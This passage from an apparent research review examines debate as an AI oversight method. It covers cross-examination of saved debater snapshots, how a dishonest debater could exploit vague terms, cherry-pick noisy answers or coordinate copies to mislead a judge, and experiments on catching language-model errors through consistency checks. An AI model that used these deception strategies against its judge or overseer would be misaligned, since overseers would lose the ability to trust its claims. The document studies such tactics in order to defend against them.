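If the judge could read precise descriptions, the debaters could halve the computation 40 times and check the one step that remained. But the descriptions are too short to be precise. At the first split, the honest debater can get around this by asking about one well-chosen bit of the memory. After that, the descriptions at both ends of the disputed stretch may be vague too. For either half, the dishonest debater can then find a meaning that makes it look right, even though no single meaning works for both.

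Now suppose the honest debater can question a snapshot from the start of the debate, and that for each bit of the memory at each step, the snapshot gives one value more than half the time. These usual values form a complete record of the computation, as if the dishonest debater had written it down at the start. The record leads to a false result, so it must contain a wrong step. The honest debater, who by assumption knows all the usual values, finds that step in 40 halvings.

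A single step involves only a few bits, so the judge can read them. If the dishonest debater states the values in its record, the judge sees that the step is wrong. If the dishonest debater changes a value, the honest debater repeatedly asks the snapshot about that bit until it returns the usual value, then quotes that answer as a contradiction.

#### Debaters with limited computing power

Both complexity results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (December 2020), conclude that the results are far too optimistic for real models. If the debaters are limited to efficient computation, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, which are roughly those with a proof short enough to write out in full and check using random numbers.

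Cross-examination can't expose the flaw in the obfuscated arguments described earlier, because neither copy knows where it is and a snapshot can answer every question consistently without revealing it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) also objects that the original theory requires the honest side to simulate AI systems for an exponential number of steps, and sets out to remove this requirement.

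For a practical debate, the theorem is mainly a reason to think that snapshots close a gap in the rules. It doesn't show how large a problem two language models could settle using snapshots.

### Sampling noise in the answers

The trillion-step argument uses repeated questions because a snapshot's answers can vary, and repetition stops a dishonest debater from protecting itself by answering at random. Suppose each answer has a 1/2 chance of contradicting the snapshot's later self. The chance that ten answers include no contradiction is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%, so the honest debater gets a usable quotation more than 99.9% of the time.

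However, the dishonest debater can use the same rule. Suppose an honest debater's snapshot makes a mistake in 5% of its answers, perhaps by misreading the question or calling a range inclusive when it isn't. The chance of at least one mistake in ten answers is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The dishonest debater can then quote a mistaken answer and leave out the correct ones.

Such a quotation could decide the debate. Under the rules, the judge should assume that one debater never lies or misleads, and that a debater caught doing so should lose. This makes sense if honest debaters never make mistakes, as the theory assumes. With sampling noise, a judge who follows this instruction will sometimes decide against the honest side because of an unlucky sample.

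#### What the judge could see instead

Barnes and colleagues let the debater choose which answer to quote. An alternative, not in their rules, is to show the judge all ten answers, or just how many contradict the debater. The calculation below compares the possible tests for the two snapshots above, treating the draws as independent.

| What the judge counts as a contradiction | Snapshot that contradicts its later self half the time | Honest snapshot that slips 5% of the time |
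|---|---|---|
| The answer to a single question | 50% | 5% |
| At least one answer in ten, picked by the opponent | 99.9% | 40.1% |
| At least three answers in ten | 94.5% | 1.2% |

With a single question, the dishonest snapshot is ten times as likely as the honest one to produce a contradiction. When the opponent can pick from ten answers, it is about 2.5 times as likely. Repeating the question catches nearly every dishonest debater, but it makes a quoted contradiction much weaker evidence of dishonesty. If the judge sees how many of the ten answers are contradictions and requires at least three, the ratio rises to about 82.

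The judge would also need to know how many different questions the opponent had tried. An honest debater that fails the three-in-ten test on 1.2% of questions has about a 21% chance of failing at least one of 20. Without a full record, the opponent could try many questions and report only those the debater failed, instead of selecting among answers.

Counting answers helps only with random errors. Suppose the honest debater's 5% error rate comes from one question in 20 that it always gets wrong. Asking that question ten times produces ten bad answers, and reporting all ten makes the honest debater look worse than quoting one would. At temperature zero, any error also appears every time or not at all, apart from rounding differences. Asking the question in several different ways should help more than repeating it.

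Someone also has to decide whether two answers differ. "Dog" and "canine" are usually the same answer, but in some arguments the difference matters. A commenter suggested using yes-or-no questions, where a debater would immediately lose if its earlier and later versions disagreed, but also noted that an opponent could then ask something so obscure and irrelevant that two honest versions might well answer differently.

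### Whether each copy knows what the other knows

Soon after publication, a commenter objected to the claim that copies know everything about each other. He imagined racing a copy of himself, each with a separate puzzle to solve. He would spend all his time on his own puzzle and know little about the other, even if he could see both puzzles and follow his copy's thoughts. Likewise, a debater may work out its own case in detail and leave its opponent's unexamined.

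One participant in the same discussion replied that the debaters were meant to share activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text, as well as weights. One model would do the computation for both sides and have two output parts, or more realistically a single output part that the software runs twice. The participant was quite uncertain about such details, but less so than about whether debate would work at all. Barnes gives the same reason in the interview with Filan, saying that the two debaters are copies and also share activations.

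This answers the objection for whatever the model computes before the two sides separate. But each debater then defends a different side and writes its own text. Many current models also reason at length before they answer, and that reasoning would differ between the sides. The designer could let each debater read the other's reasoning, but the puzzle objection already allows for this, because being able to read someone's work is different from spending effort on it.

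This assumption matters more for larger arguments. In the "between 5 and 10" example, the honest debater doesn't have to predict anything, since it can ask the snapshot before choosing what to attack. In the trillion-step example, it can't ask about every bit of memory at every step, so it must already know where the usual answers go wrong. The complexity result was meant to cover these larger arguments.

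### A game that may have no equilibrium

A dishonest debater under cross-examination does better if its snapshots agree with what it says later, and if its opponent can't predict what the snapshots will say. These two conditions conflict because the opponent is also a copy, so whatever lets the snapshots coordinate may also let the opponent predict them. Barnes and colleagues suspect that this game has no equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies the two sides use, at least one side could gain by changing its own.

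In a simplified version, two teams of two play rock-paper-scissors, and all four players are copies of one model. A team loses if its members play different moves, and teammates have no secret way to coordinate.

No fixed choice is safe, because a team that always plays rock loses to one that always plays paper, paper loses to scissors, and scissors loses to rock. Random play doesn't help either, because if each member of a team chooses at random, the two match only one time in three. A team that always plays rock then beats them in 7/9 of the games, 6/9 because their moves don't match and 1/9 because they both play scissors.

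No other mixture is safe either. If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, we can add up a team's average scores against three opponents, one that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors. When the team's two moves match, it beats one opponent, loses to another and draws with the third, for a total of 0. When they don't match, it loses to all three, for a total of −3. If the moves match with probability M, the three averages therefore add up to −3(1 − M). If M is less than 1, at least one average is negative, so the team loses on average to that opponent. If M is 1, both members must always play the same fixed move, because they choose independently, and one of the three opponents always beats that move.

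The two teams have identical options, so an equilibrium would require a strategy that never loses on average, and no such strategy exists. This argument treats each team as one player. If the four members count as separate players, random play by all of them is an equilibrium, because no member can gain by changing alone. The team version is closer to cross-examination, since a debater and its snapshots have the same weights and training changes them together.

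A secret signal would solve the teams' problem, since both members could use it to pick the same random move. A debater could try something similar by writing a private note about what its terms mean before the software saves the snapshot. The note would make its answers consistent, but it would also commit the debater to one meaning, which the honest debater could discover by asking.

In practice, training might go in circles. A model might learn one way of interpreting vague terms, abandon it when its opponent learns to expect it, and later return to it. Barnes and colleagues say only that training might behave strangely or become unstable.

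### Whether both debaters are equally exposed

In an online exchange in August 2024, a commenter called bhauth proposed the example of the inventor with the endless supply of electricity to show how a judge who doesn't understand the physics could be fooled. Shah replied, among other things, that the opponent could cross-examine the inventor and show that in other contexts it would agree that machines producing endless electricity are impossible. He described cross-examination as roughly "wiping memory and asking a new question".

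Bhauth replied that the debaters are the same AI with different contexts, so whatever cross-examination reveals about one is also true of the other. Shah agreed but didn't see a problem. He argued that a debater using the honest strategy gives the same answer in every context, while one using the dishonest strategy sometimes says the machines are possible and sometimes says they aren't.

Bhauth then asked why anyone with an honest strategy would need a debate, since they could use that strategy to answer the question. Bhauth added that if only dishonest debaters change their answers, the trainer could use that fact directly. Shah answered that nobody has to identify the honest strategy beforehand. If the rules penalise inconsistency, any debater that answers honestly has an advantage, so training should favour honesty.

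Bhauth's last objection was that this gives training two goals, persuading the judge and staying consistent, and that the second is poorly defined. An argument may have many parts, several of which depend on the same assumption, and it is unclear how much each contradiction should count. Shah did not address this objection in his next reply, where he discussed how well judges can understand debaters.

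Shah's answer explains why two debaters who face the same questions may not face the same risk, since only the dishonest one needs to change its story. The honest debater's advantage shrinks as honest debaters make more slips, and the rule that lets an opponent choose among ten answers shrinks it further. Bhauth's question about how to count contradictions therefore matters in practice, because a debater who slips in one of ten answers should not get the same penalty as a debater who slips in five.

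Under the rules of Barnes and colleagues, the snapshot still has the context in which it made its claim, including the side it has to defend. It can reveal that the debater has changed a meaning, but it may keep defending a false conclusion consistently. In Shah's description, the copy's memory is wiped, so it doesn't know that it is supposed to defend the box and will probably say what the model usually says about such machines.

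Bhauth's question about simply asking is a much stronger objection to using the wiped copy. Without its role, the copy is on neither the inventor's side nor the opponent's, so questioning it amounts to asking the model directly. If the model believes something false, the wiped copy will say so, and its answer will count against whichever debater is defending the truth. A snapshot with its role intact avoids this problem because it can consistently defend a true answer that the model would otherwise deny.

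### Later versions and tests

The rules of December 2020 still included cross-examination. In Barnes and Christiano's version, the software saves a copy of the debater whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what it meant. Barnes told Filan that the team in effect defined a statement's meaning as the explanation its author would have given immediately after writing it.

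Under the later rules, a debater must also give up a small part of its score to choose what to argue about next. An honest debater can win those points back by leading the judge to a real mistake, but a dishonest one that keeps attacking a sound argument keeps losing points. This matters for cross-examination because a snapshot's helpful answer is of little use if the debate never reaches the claim that the answer undermines.

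The original project's evidence for cross-examination is informal. Barnes and colleagues write that it "seems to help in practice" and looked promising in several examples, but they don't report success rates with and without it. The human debaters also used substitutes for snapshots, and people, unlike a restored model, remember what they have heard.

More recently, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* trained language models to debate, using maths problems with known answers and a language model as judge. When the researchers trained a single model directly on the judge's scores, the scores kept rising while accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Training through debate reduced this problem. The paper compares debate with no debate, so it can't show what cross-examination would add.

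In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou tested trained agents on long reasoning tasks using prover-estimator debate, the protocol without cross-examination described in the previous section. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but the incentives still went wrong. Prover-estimator debate differs from debate under the snapshot rules, but the result is a reason not to rely on the NEXP theorem until someone has trained models under those rules.

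## Cross-examination as a test for errors: experiments on language models

Researchers have also tested a simpler form of cross-examination outside debate. A model answers a question, and an examiner asks it further questions and then decides whether the first answer was true. The working assumption is that a false claim is more likely than a true one to conflict with the model's other answers.

True statements can't contradict each other, but a false claim can contradict other facts the model has learned. In *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023), for example, a model claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asks who the god of marriage is, the model names Hymenaeus and describes Hera as the wife of Zeus and a goddess of marriage. The examiner concludes that the claim is false.

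As with questions to snapshots, how much a clash proves depends on how often true claims clash too.

### An examiner and a copy of itself

The procedure has three stages:

1. The examiner reads the claim and writes questions to test it, which the model that made the claim answers one at a time.
2. The examiner reads the answers and may ask follow-up questions, for up to five turns.
3. The examiner calls the claim correct or incorrect. The researchers treat any other verdict as a rejection.

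Neither side could look anything up. In two of the three settings, the examiner was a copy of the model it questioned, so it had no extra facts and could only direct the other copy to knowledge that the original question had not brought out. An examination took six or seven questions on average.

Cohen and colleagues used 1,000 questions from each of four sets. TriviaQA contains trivia, Natural Questions contains real search queries, and LAMA and PopQA ask for simple facts such as a film's director. *Precision* is the share of rejected claims that are false, and *recall* is the share of false claims that the examiner rejects. The table shows results for GPT-3 examining each of its own claims three times, with a majority vote deciding whether to reject the claim. The last column is calculated from the others.

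| Question set | Claims that were false | Precision | Recall | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 20.2% | 80.7% | 77.9% | 5% |
| TriviaQA | 25.8% | 83.1% | 72.1% | 5% |
| Natural Questions | 49.9% | 79.3% | 76.8% | 20% |
| PopQA | 56.1% | 82.2% | 71.4% | 20% |

Precision is similar on all four sets, but a rejection is much stronger evidence of an error on LAMA than on Natural Questions. In 1,000 LAMA claims, the examiner would reject about 157 of the 202 false ones and 38 of the 798 true ones. On Natural Questions, it would reject about 100 of 501 true claims. A rejection therefore multiplies the odds that a claim is false by about 16 on LAMA and by less than 4 on Natural Questions. GPT-3 probably also gave more wrong answers about true claims where it had learned fewer of the relevant facts.

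Asking GPT-3 whether it was sure caught only 18% to 23% of its false claims, though this takes one question instead of several. ChatGPT did somewhat better than GPT-3 at cross-examining its own claims, with recall of 76% to 84% and precision of 82% to 87%.

#### Follow-up questions or repetition

Cohen and colleagues attribute much of this performance to the follow-up questions. They report that without follow-ups, GPT-3's F1 score on Natural Questions, which combines precision and recall, fell from 78.0 to 68.3. But the 78.0 comes from a majority vote among three examinations, and a single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5.

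The three examinations differed because the examiner sampled different follow-up questions, so the version without follow-ups was presumably a single run. If so, follow-ups added between 0.2 and 3.9 points across the four sets, while repeating the examination added between 4.2 and 9.5. Much of the apparent benefit of follow-ups would then come from voting.

#### Lies and mistakes

The researchers also told the models to write false answers on purpose. When the majority of three examinations decided the verdict, GPT-3 rejected 98.5% of these answers on TriviaQA, compared with 72.1% of its ordinary mistakes. The two models were each tested on four sets, and they rejected the deliberate falsehoods more often than the mistakes in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was GPT-3 on LAMA, where it rejected 75.8% of the falsehoods and 77.9% of its mistakes.

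Some invented answers were absurd, such as that Fontenay is in the country of Antarctica, which makes the comparison less informative. Still, the result fits the earlier example of the inventor with the hidden battery, in which a lie is easier to expose than a sincere mistake.

#### Why false claims survive

Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations by hand. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the model had also answered at least one of the examiner's questions wrongly. For example, a model claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices (corners). When the examiner asked how many vertices it has, the model repeated "eight" and added that three edges meet at each. An octahedron has six vertices with four edges at each, so the model was describing a cube.

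A better question could expose the model's false belief that an octahedron has eight vertices, even if the examiner shared it. For any convex polyhedron, the number of vertices minus the number of edges plus the number of faces must equal 2. If the model correctly said that an octahedron has 12 edges and 8 faces, its answers would give 8 − 12 + 8 = 4. The examiner could then tell that something was wrong without knowing the right number of vertices. Many facts, such as the date of a minor treaty, aren't linked to other facts by a rule like this.

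### Questions taken from an explanation

With free-form questions, the examiner has to judge whether each answer conflicts with the claim. *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) instead generates yes-or-no questions along with the answers that a consistent model should give. Its program breaks a multiple-choice question, a model's answer and the model's explanation into short subject-predicate-object statements. It selects statements that connect an answer option to the explanation, and a language model turns them into questions. A reply that differs from the expected answer counts as an inconsistency.

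In one example, a model reads about two guests at a charity dinner and must say who is giving. One guest was donating items for an auction and the other was handing out flyers. The model wrote that the first was giving items and the second was giving information, then chose the second guest. One generated question asks whether donating items implies that the first guest is giving items, and the expected answer is "yes". Another asks whether donating items is giving, and the expected answer is "no". The "yes" comes from the model's explanation and the "no" fits its final choice, so a model can hardly give both answers.

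Eight annotators rated questions based on 20 explanations, all written by the model Flan-UL2. The best version of the program produced a good question with the right expected answer 45% of the time, a flawed one 25% of the time and nothing usable 30% of the time. For the best language model working without the program, the figures were 38%, 55% and 7%. Counting only the questions each method produced, 64% of the program's were good, compared with 41% of the language model's.

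Villa and colleagues measured only the quality of the questions, not how many errors the questions would catch. A wrong expected answer would also raise a false alarm about a consistent model.

### Asking the same question again

An examiner is unnecessary if asking the original question again exposes the same errors as cross-examination. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, had GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people. They sampled 20 more passages from each prompt at temperature 1. In their best method, a language model checks each sentence of the original passage against every sample. If 15 of the 20 samples don't support a sentence, its score is 0.75. A passage's average score had a correlation of 0.78 with people's ratings of how inaccurate the passage was.

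Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, apply a similar idea to short answers. They sample ten answers and group those that mean the same thing, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. If the groups have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the *semantic entropy* is

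−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

Semantic entropy is zero if all the answers have the same meaning, and it rises as they spread over more meanings. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time. When entropy was calculated without grouping the answers by meaning, the figure was 69%.

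An invented example shows what these methods can and can't detect. A model answers five questions, each about the year of a different event. It then answers each question five more times, and finally answers five reworded versions of each one.

| Case | Correct year | First answer | Same question again | Reworded questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known fact | 1912 | 1912 | 1912 five times | 1912 five times |
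| Right answer, noisy samples | 1768 | 1768 | 1768, 1771, 1768, 1768, 1765 | 1768, 1768, 1770, 1768, 1768 |
| Random error | 1847 | 1851 | 1847, 1839, 1847, 1851, 1860 | 1847, 1851, 1847, 1843, 1839 |
| Error tied to the wording | 1903 | 1905 | 1905 five times | 1903 four times, 1905 once |
| False belief | 1874 | 1878 | 1878 five times | 1878 five times |

Four of the five new samples disagree with the random error, and their semantic entropy is about 1.9 bits. In the second row, two samples disagree with the right answer and the entropy is about 1.4 bits, so a strict threshold would wrongly flag that answer as an error. The last two rows are systematic errors. Their samples all agree and have zero entropy, like those for the known fact, and further samples would look the same.

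Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't address systematic errors. In the University of Oxford's (2024) announcement of the study, Farquhar called confident, systematic failures the most dangerous. The method's success suggests that many errors made by the 2023 models they tested were random. The method may catch a smaller share of newer models' errors, since Shen and Yao found that larger models and reasoning models tend to concentrate on one wrong answer.

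### Rewording the question or asking a second model

In the invented table, rewording exposes the error in the fourth row but not the false belief in the fifth. A second model that doesn't share the false belief could expose it.

*SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested both remedies. In one example, ChatGPT was asked "Is 3691 a prime number?" and repeatedly said no, first giving 7 and 13 as factors and then 7 and 19. When asked whether the only factors of 3691 were itself and one, it correctly said yes. Comparing only the yes-or-no answers to the original question would miss the error. However, the changing factors are a warning, and a single division shows that 7 is not a factor.

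The researchers asked GPT-3.5 each original question ten more times, or asked it ten reworded versions once each. They also asked a second model, Guanaco-33B, the reworded questions. The first two rows of the table show the percentage of false answers caught. The last two show the percentage of comparisons in which a false answer looked more suspicious than a true one, so guessing would score 50.

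| Test | Same question, GPT-3.5 | Reworded, GPT-3.5 | Reworded, Guanaco-33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about primes | 48.2 | 93.2 | 94.4 |
| False claims about US senators | 29.6 | 97.0 | 45.6 |
| HotpotQA | 74.2 | 81.3 | 88.0 |
| Natural Questions | 70.5 | 77.2 | 72.7 |

The first two rows probably exaggerate the benefit of rewording. Every number in the first test was prime, so the right answer was always "yes", and a model that said "yes" to every reworded question would have caught every false claim. The senator test has the same problem, because the right answer was always "no". The two sets of open questions don't have this problem, and rewording improved the score by about 7 points on both.

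The second model helped on HotpotQA but did worse than rewording alone on Natural Questions. On the senator questions, it often declined to answer because it lacked the information. A different model helps here only if it knows enough about the subject.

These results are the best available evidence that varied questions reveal errors that repeated sampling misses, but Cohen and colleagues didn't compare their examinations with an equal number of new answers to the original question. Their examiners reworded the original question in about 60% of the examinations read by hand, so rewording alone may explain some of their success.

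### What an inconsistency shows

A contradiction proves that at least one of two statements is false, but not which one. In about 45% of the cases where Cohen and colleagues' examiner rejected a true claim, the model had given a wrong answer to one of the examiner's questions. In those cases, the contradiction could be real even though the original claim was correct.

An apparent contradiction may also come from a misunderstood question, sampling noise or a mistake by whoever compares the answers. Farquhar and colleagues report a false alarm in which a model dated the launch of a television service to 1 October 1998 in some samples and to 1998 in another, and their program treated these as different answers. Between 9% and 15% of the examinations in *LM vs LM* ended without a clear verdict, and the rule that counts these as rejections can also flag a true claim as false.

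Several controls would help to separate the causes:

| Possible cause | Control | Sign that this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Ask each question many times in identical contexts | The answers to a single question vary |
| Misunderstood question | Use several wordings and ask what the model takes each to mean | The clash appears only with some wordings |
| Pressure from the examiner | Ask the same questions in a fresh context that doesn't mention the claim | The clash disappears |
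| Error in a side answer | Ask related questions about both statements | The other answers fit the original claim better |
| Error in comparing answers | Have a person check a sample of the reported clashes | The answers turn out to be compatible |

Suppose three out of ten fresh copies answer a follow-up question in a way that contradicts a claim. If repeating the original question also changes the answer three times in ten, the contradictions may be only sampling noise. If the original answer never changes, the contradictions show an inconsistency that resampling missed. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't replace this control, because it hides the variation without showing how close the model was to a different answer.

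The noise control can miss a systematic misunderstanding, since the model may misread the same phrase every time. Rewording helps, but the new wording must keep the same meaning. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to check this and discarded rewordings that failed, but that model could make the same mistake as the one being examined.

Researchers should also examine claims they know to be true and report how often these fail, because the rate can vary widely, as it did between LAMA and Natural Questions. None of these controls detects a false belief that fits all the model's other answers. Random variation is a more basic problem, and Villa and colleagues acknowledge that it may explain some of the inconsistencies they attribute to the model's explanations.

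### Same-model and different-model examiners

No published experiment appears to have compared same-model and different-model examiners on the same claims using equal compute. Cohen and colleagues had ChatGPT examine claims by LLaMA-7B but didn't have LLaMA-7B examine its own claims. ChatGPT was also much more accurate on the original questions, so it may have rejected some claims because they conflicted with its own correct answers.

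Manakul and colleagues compared GPT-3 and ChatGPT as checkers of GPT-3's passages, with four samples each. The correlation with human ratings was 0.73 for GPT-3 and 0.76 for ChatGPT. But the checkers only had to decide whether one text supported a sentence from another, so the comparison mainly tests reading ability.

The closest recent test concerns review rather than questioning. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Reviewers looked for the errors in a fresh context. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of them, while one by Claude and one by a different model found 56.7%.

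That result doesn't show that the difference between the models was responsible. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may just be a better reviewer for this task. Song matched the number of calls rather than the amount of computation, and couldn't verify all of the same-model records. The two models did find partly different errors. Both found 41% of the errors that either found, compared with 52% for separate reviews by the same model.

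The study is also relevant to Anchan and Sen's hypothesis that a copy reviews work better in a fresh context. Claude's F1 score was 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the session where it had written the work, which is not a significant difference. The new session also lacked the original request, so the reviewer's memory of writing the work was not the only difference between the sessions.

As with voting, a second model may share the first one's mistakes. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) compared models that judged claims against fixed evidence. A large Qwen model and a Gemma model were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. Their errors overlapped more than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. Adding an auditor from another model family gave no clear improvement.

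A second model can also check an answer without asking any questions. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett, 2026) proposes catching the first model's confident errors by measuring how improbable the answer's words are under a second model, which takes only one pass through the text. But in an earlier test by Manakul and colleagues, the average improbability of GPT-3's words under LLaMA-30B had a correlation of only 0.22 with human ratings, compared with 0.57 for GPT-3's own probabilities. They suggest that models write differently, so a second model may assign a low probability to a true sentence merely because of its style.
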